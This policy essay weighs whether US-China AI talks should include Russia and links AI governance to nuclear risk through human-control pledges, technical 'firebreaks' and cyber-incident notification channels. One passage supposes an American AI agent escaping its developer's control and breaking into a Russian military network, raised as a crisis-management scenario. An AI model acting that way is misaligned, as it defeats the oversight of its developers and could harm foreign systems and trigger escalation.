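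### Should AI talks stay between two countries?

Small groups reach agreement more easily. If each government independently had an 80 per cent chance of accepting a proposed text, the chance that all would accept it would be 64 per cent with two governments, 51 per cent with three and 13 per cent with all nine nuclear states. Russia also has no frontier models to test, so it could add little to a discussion of testing methods. It might demand relief from sanctions before signing anything.

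Two countries can start an agreement and others can join later. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted much of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s, and China and France refused to join until 1992. That was a long wait, but the treaty would have been much harder to write if both had taken part in the negotiations from the start.

An AI incident could involve a country outside the talks. Suppose an American AI agent escaped its developer's control and broke into a Russian military network. The United States has agreed to set up a way of telling China about such an accident, but has no similar arrangement with Russia. It could use the Washington-Moscow hotline, which has existed since 1963, but Russian officials would have to decide, perhaps very quickly, whether to believe a kind of explanation they had never discussed in advance.

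Moscow also cannot know everything that Washington and Beijing tell each other about military AI, and it may suspect them of making rules that Russia will have to accept. RUSI's study of Russian doctrine finds some signs that Moscow already has mixed feelings about China's rise as a nuclear power, partly because the United States may respond by placing more missiles in the Pacific. A private understanding between the United States and China on AI could add to that unease. So far, Russia has complained about the talks and asked to take part, but has made no threats over them.

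On balance, it makes sense for the United States and China to discuss model testing without Russia. But leaving Russia out of rules on AI in nuclear command and early warning would be a mistake, because its warning systems and decisions could start a war.

### Connecting the AI and nuclear talks

The Arms Control Association proposes that the major nuclear states formally commit to keeping effective human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France already made such a pledge in 2022, and China agreed to the principle with the United States in 2024. Russia has made no equally clear promise, but Alimov has appealed to human control when criticising Washington, so Russian diplomats would find it awkward to reject the idea.

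Agreeing on what the promise of human control means would be harder. Russia might have to explain what role people play in Perimeter, its Soviet-era retaliation system, and North Korea's law on automatic strikes seems to contradict the principle outright. A president with five minutes to choose from a list of options written by software would still formally be in control. The Arms Control Association warns that leaders under stress tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgment, and says that nuclear states have not held sustained discussions on how to apply the principle.

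It also recommends technical talks on "firebreaks", automatic barriers that would stop AI from taking steps towards nuclear escalation. For example, a program that studies satellite images could warn an officer but have no connection to the systems that raise alert levels or transmit launch orders. Governments would never let rivals inspect these systems closely, so they could not verify each other's firebreaks. Each government would still have good reason to build them, because they would protect it from its own software's mistakes.

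Two other proposals, both from the Arms Control Association, look less likely to succeed with Russia. It wants nuclear states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation and to declare that nuclear weapons exist only to deter nuclear attack. But Russia is moving towards earlier strikes, if Kaushal is right, and its published policy allows nuclear use in response to a conventional attack that critically threatens its sovereignty or territory.

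The dialogue the three leaders promised in Shenzhen is the obvious place to start. Trump and Xi could ask Putin to endorse what they have reportedly agreed about human involvement in military decisions, and then invite Britain and France to do the same. India and Pakistan might make each other a similar promise, since they already exchange lists of nuclear facilities every January under an agreement not to attack them.

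The United States and Russia could use an older arrangement to warn each other about AI incidents. In 2013 they agreed to notify each other of serious cyber incidents through the centres they had set up in the 1980s to reduce nuclear risks. Extending this to AI would not require a new treaty or give Russia access to American models. Russia might still suspect that a warning was a cover story, but the warning would be easier to believe because it is embarrassing for a government to admit it has lost control of its own software.
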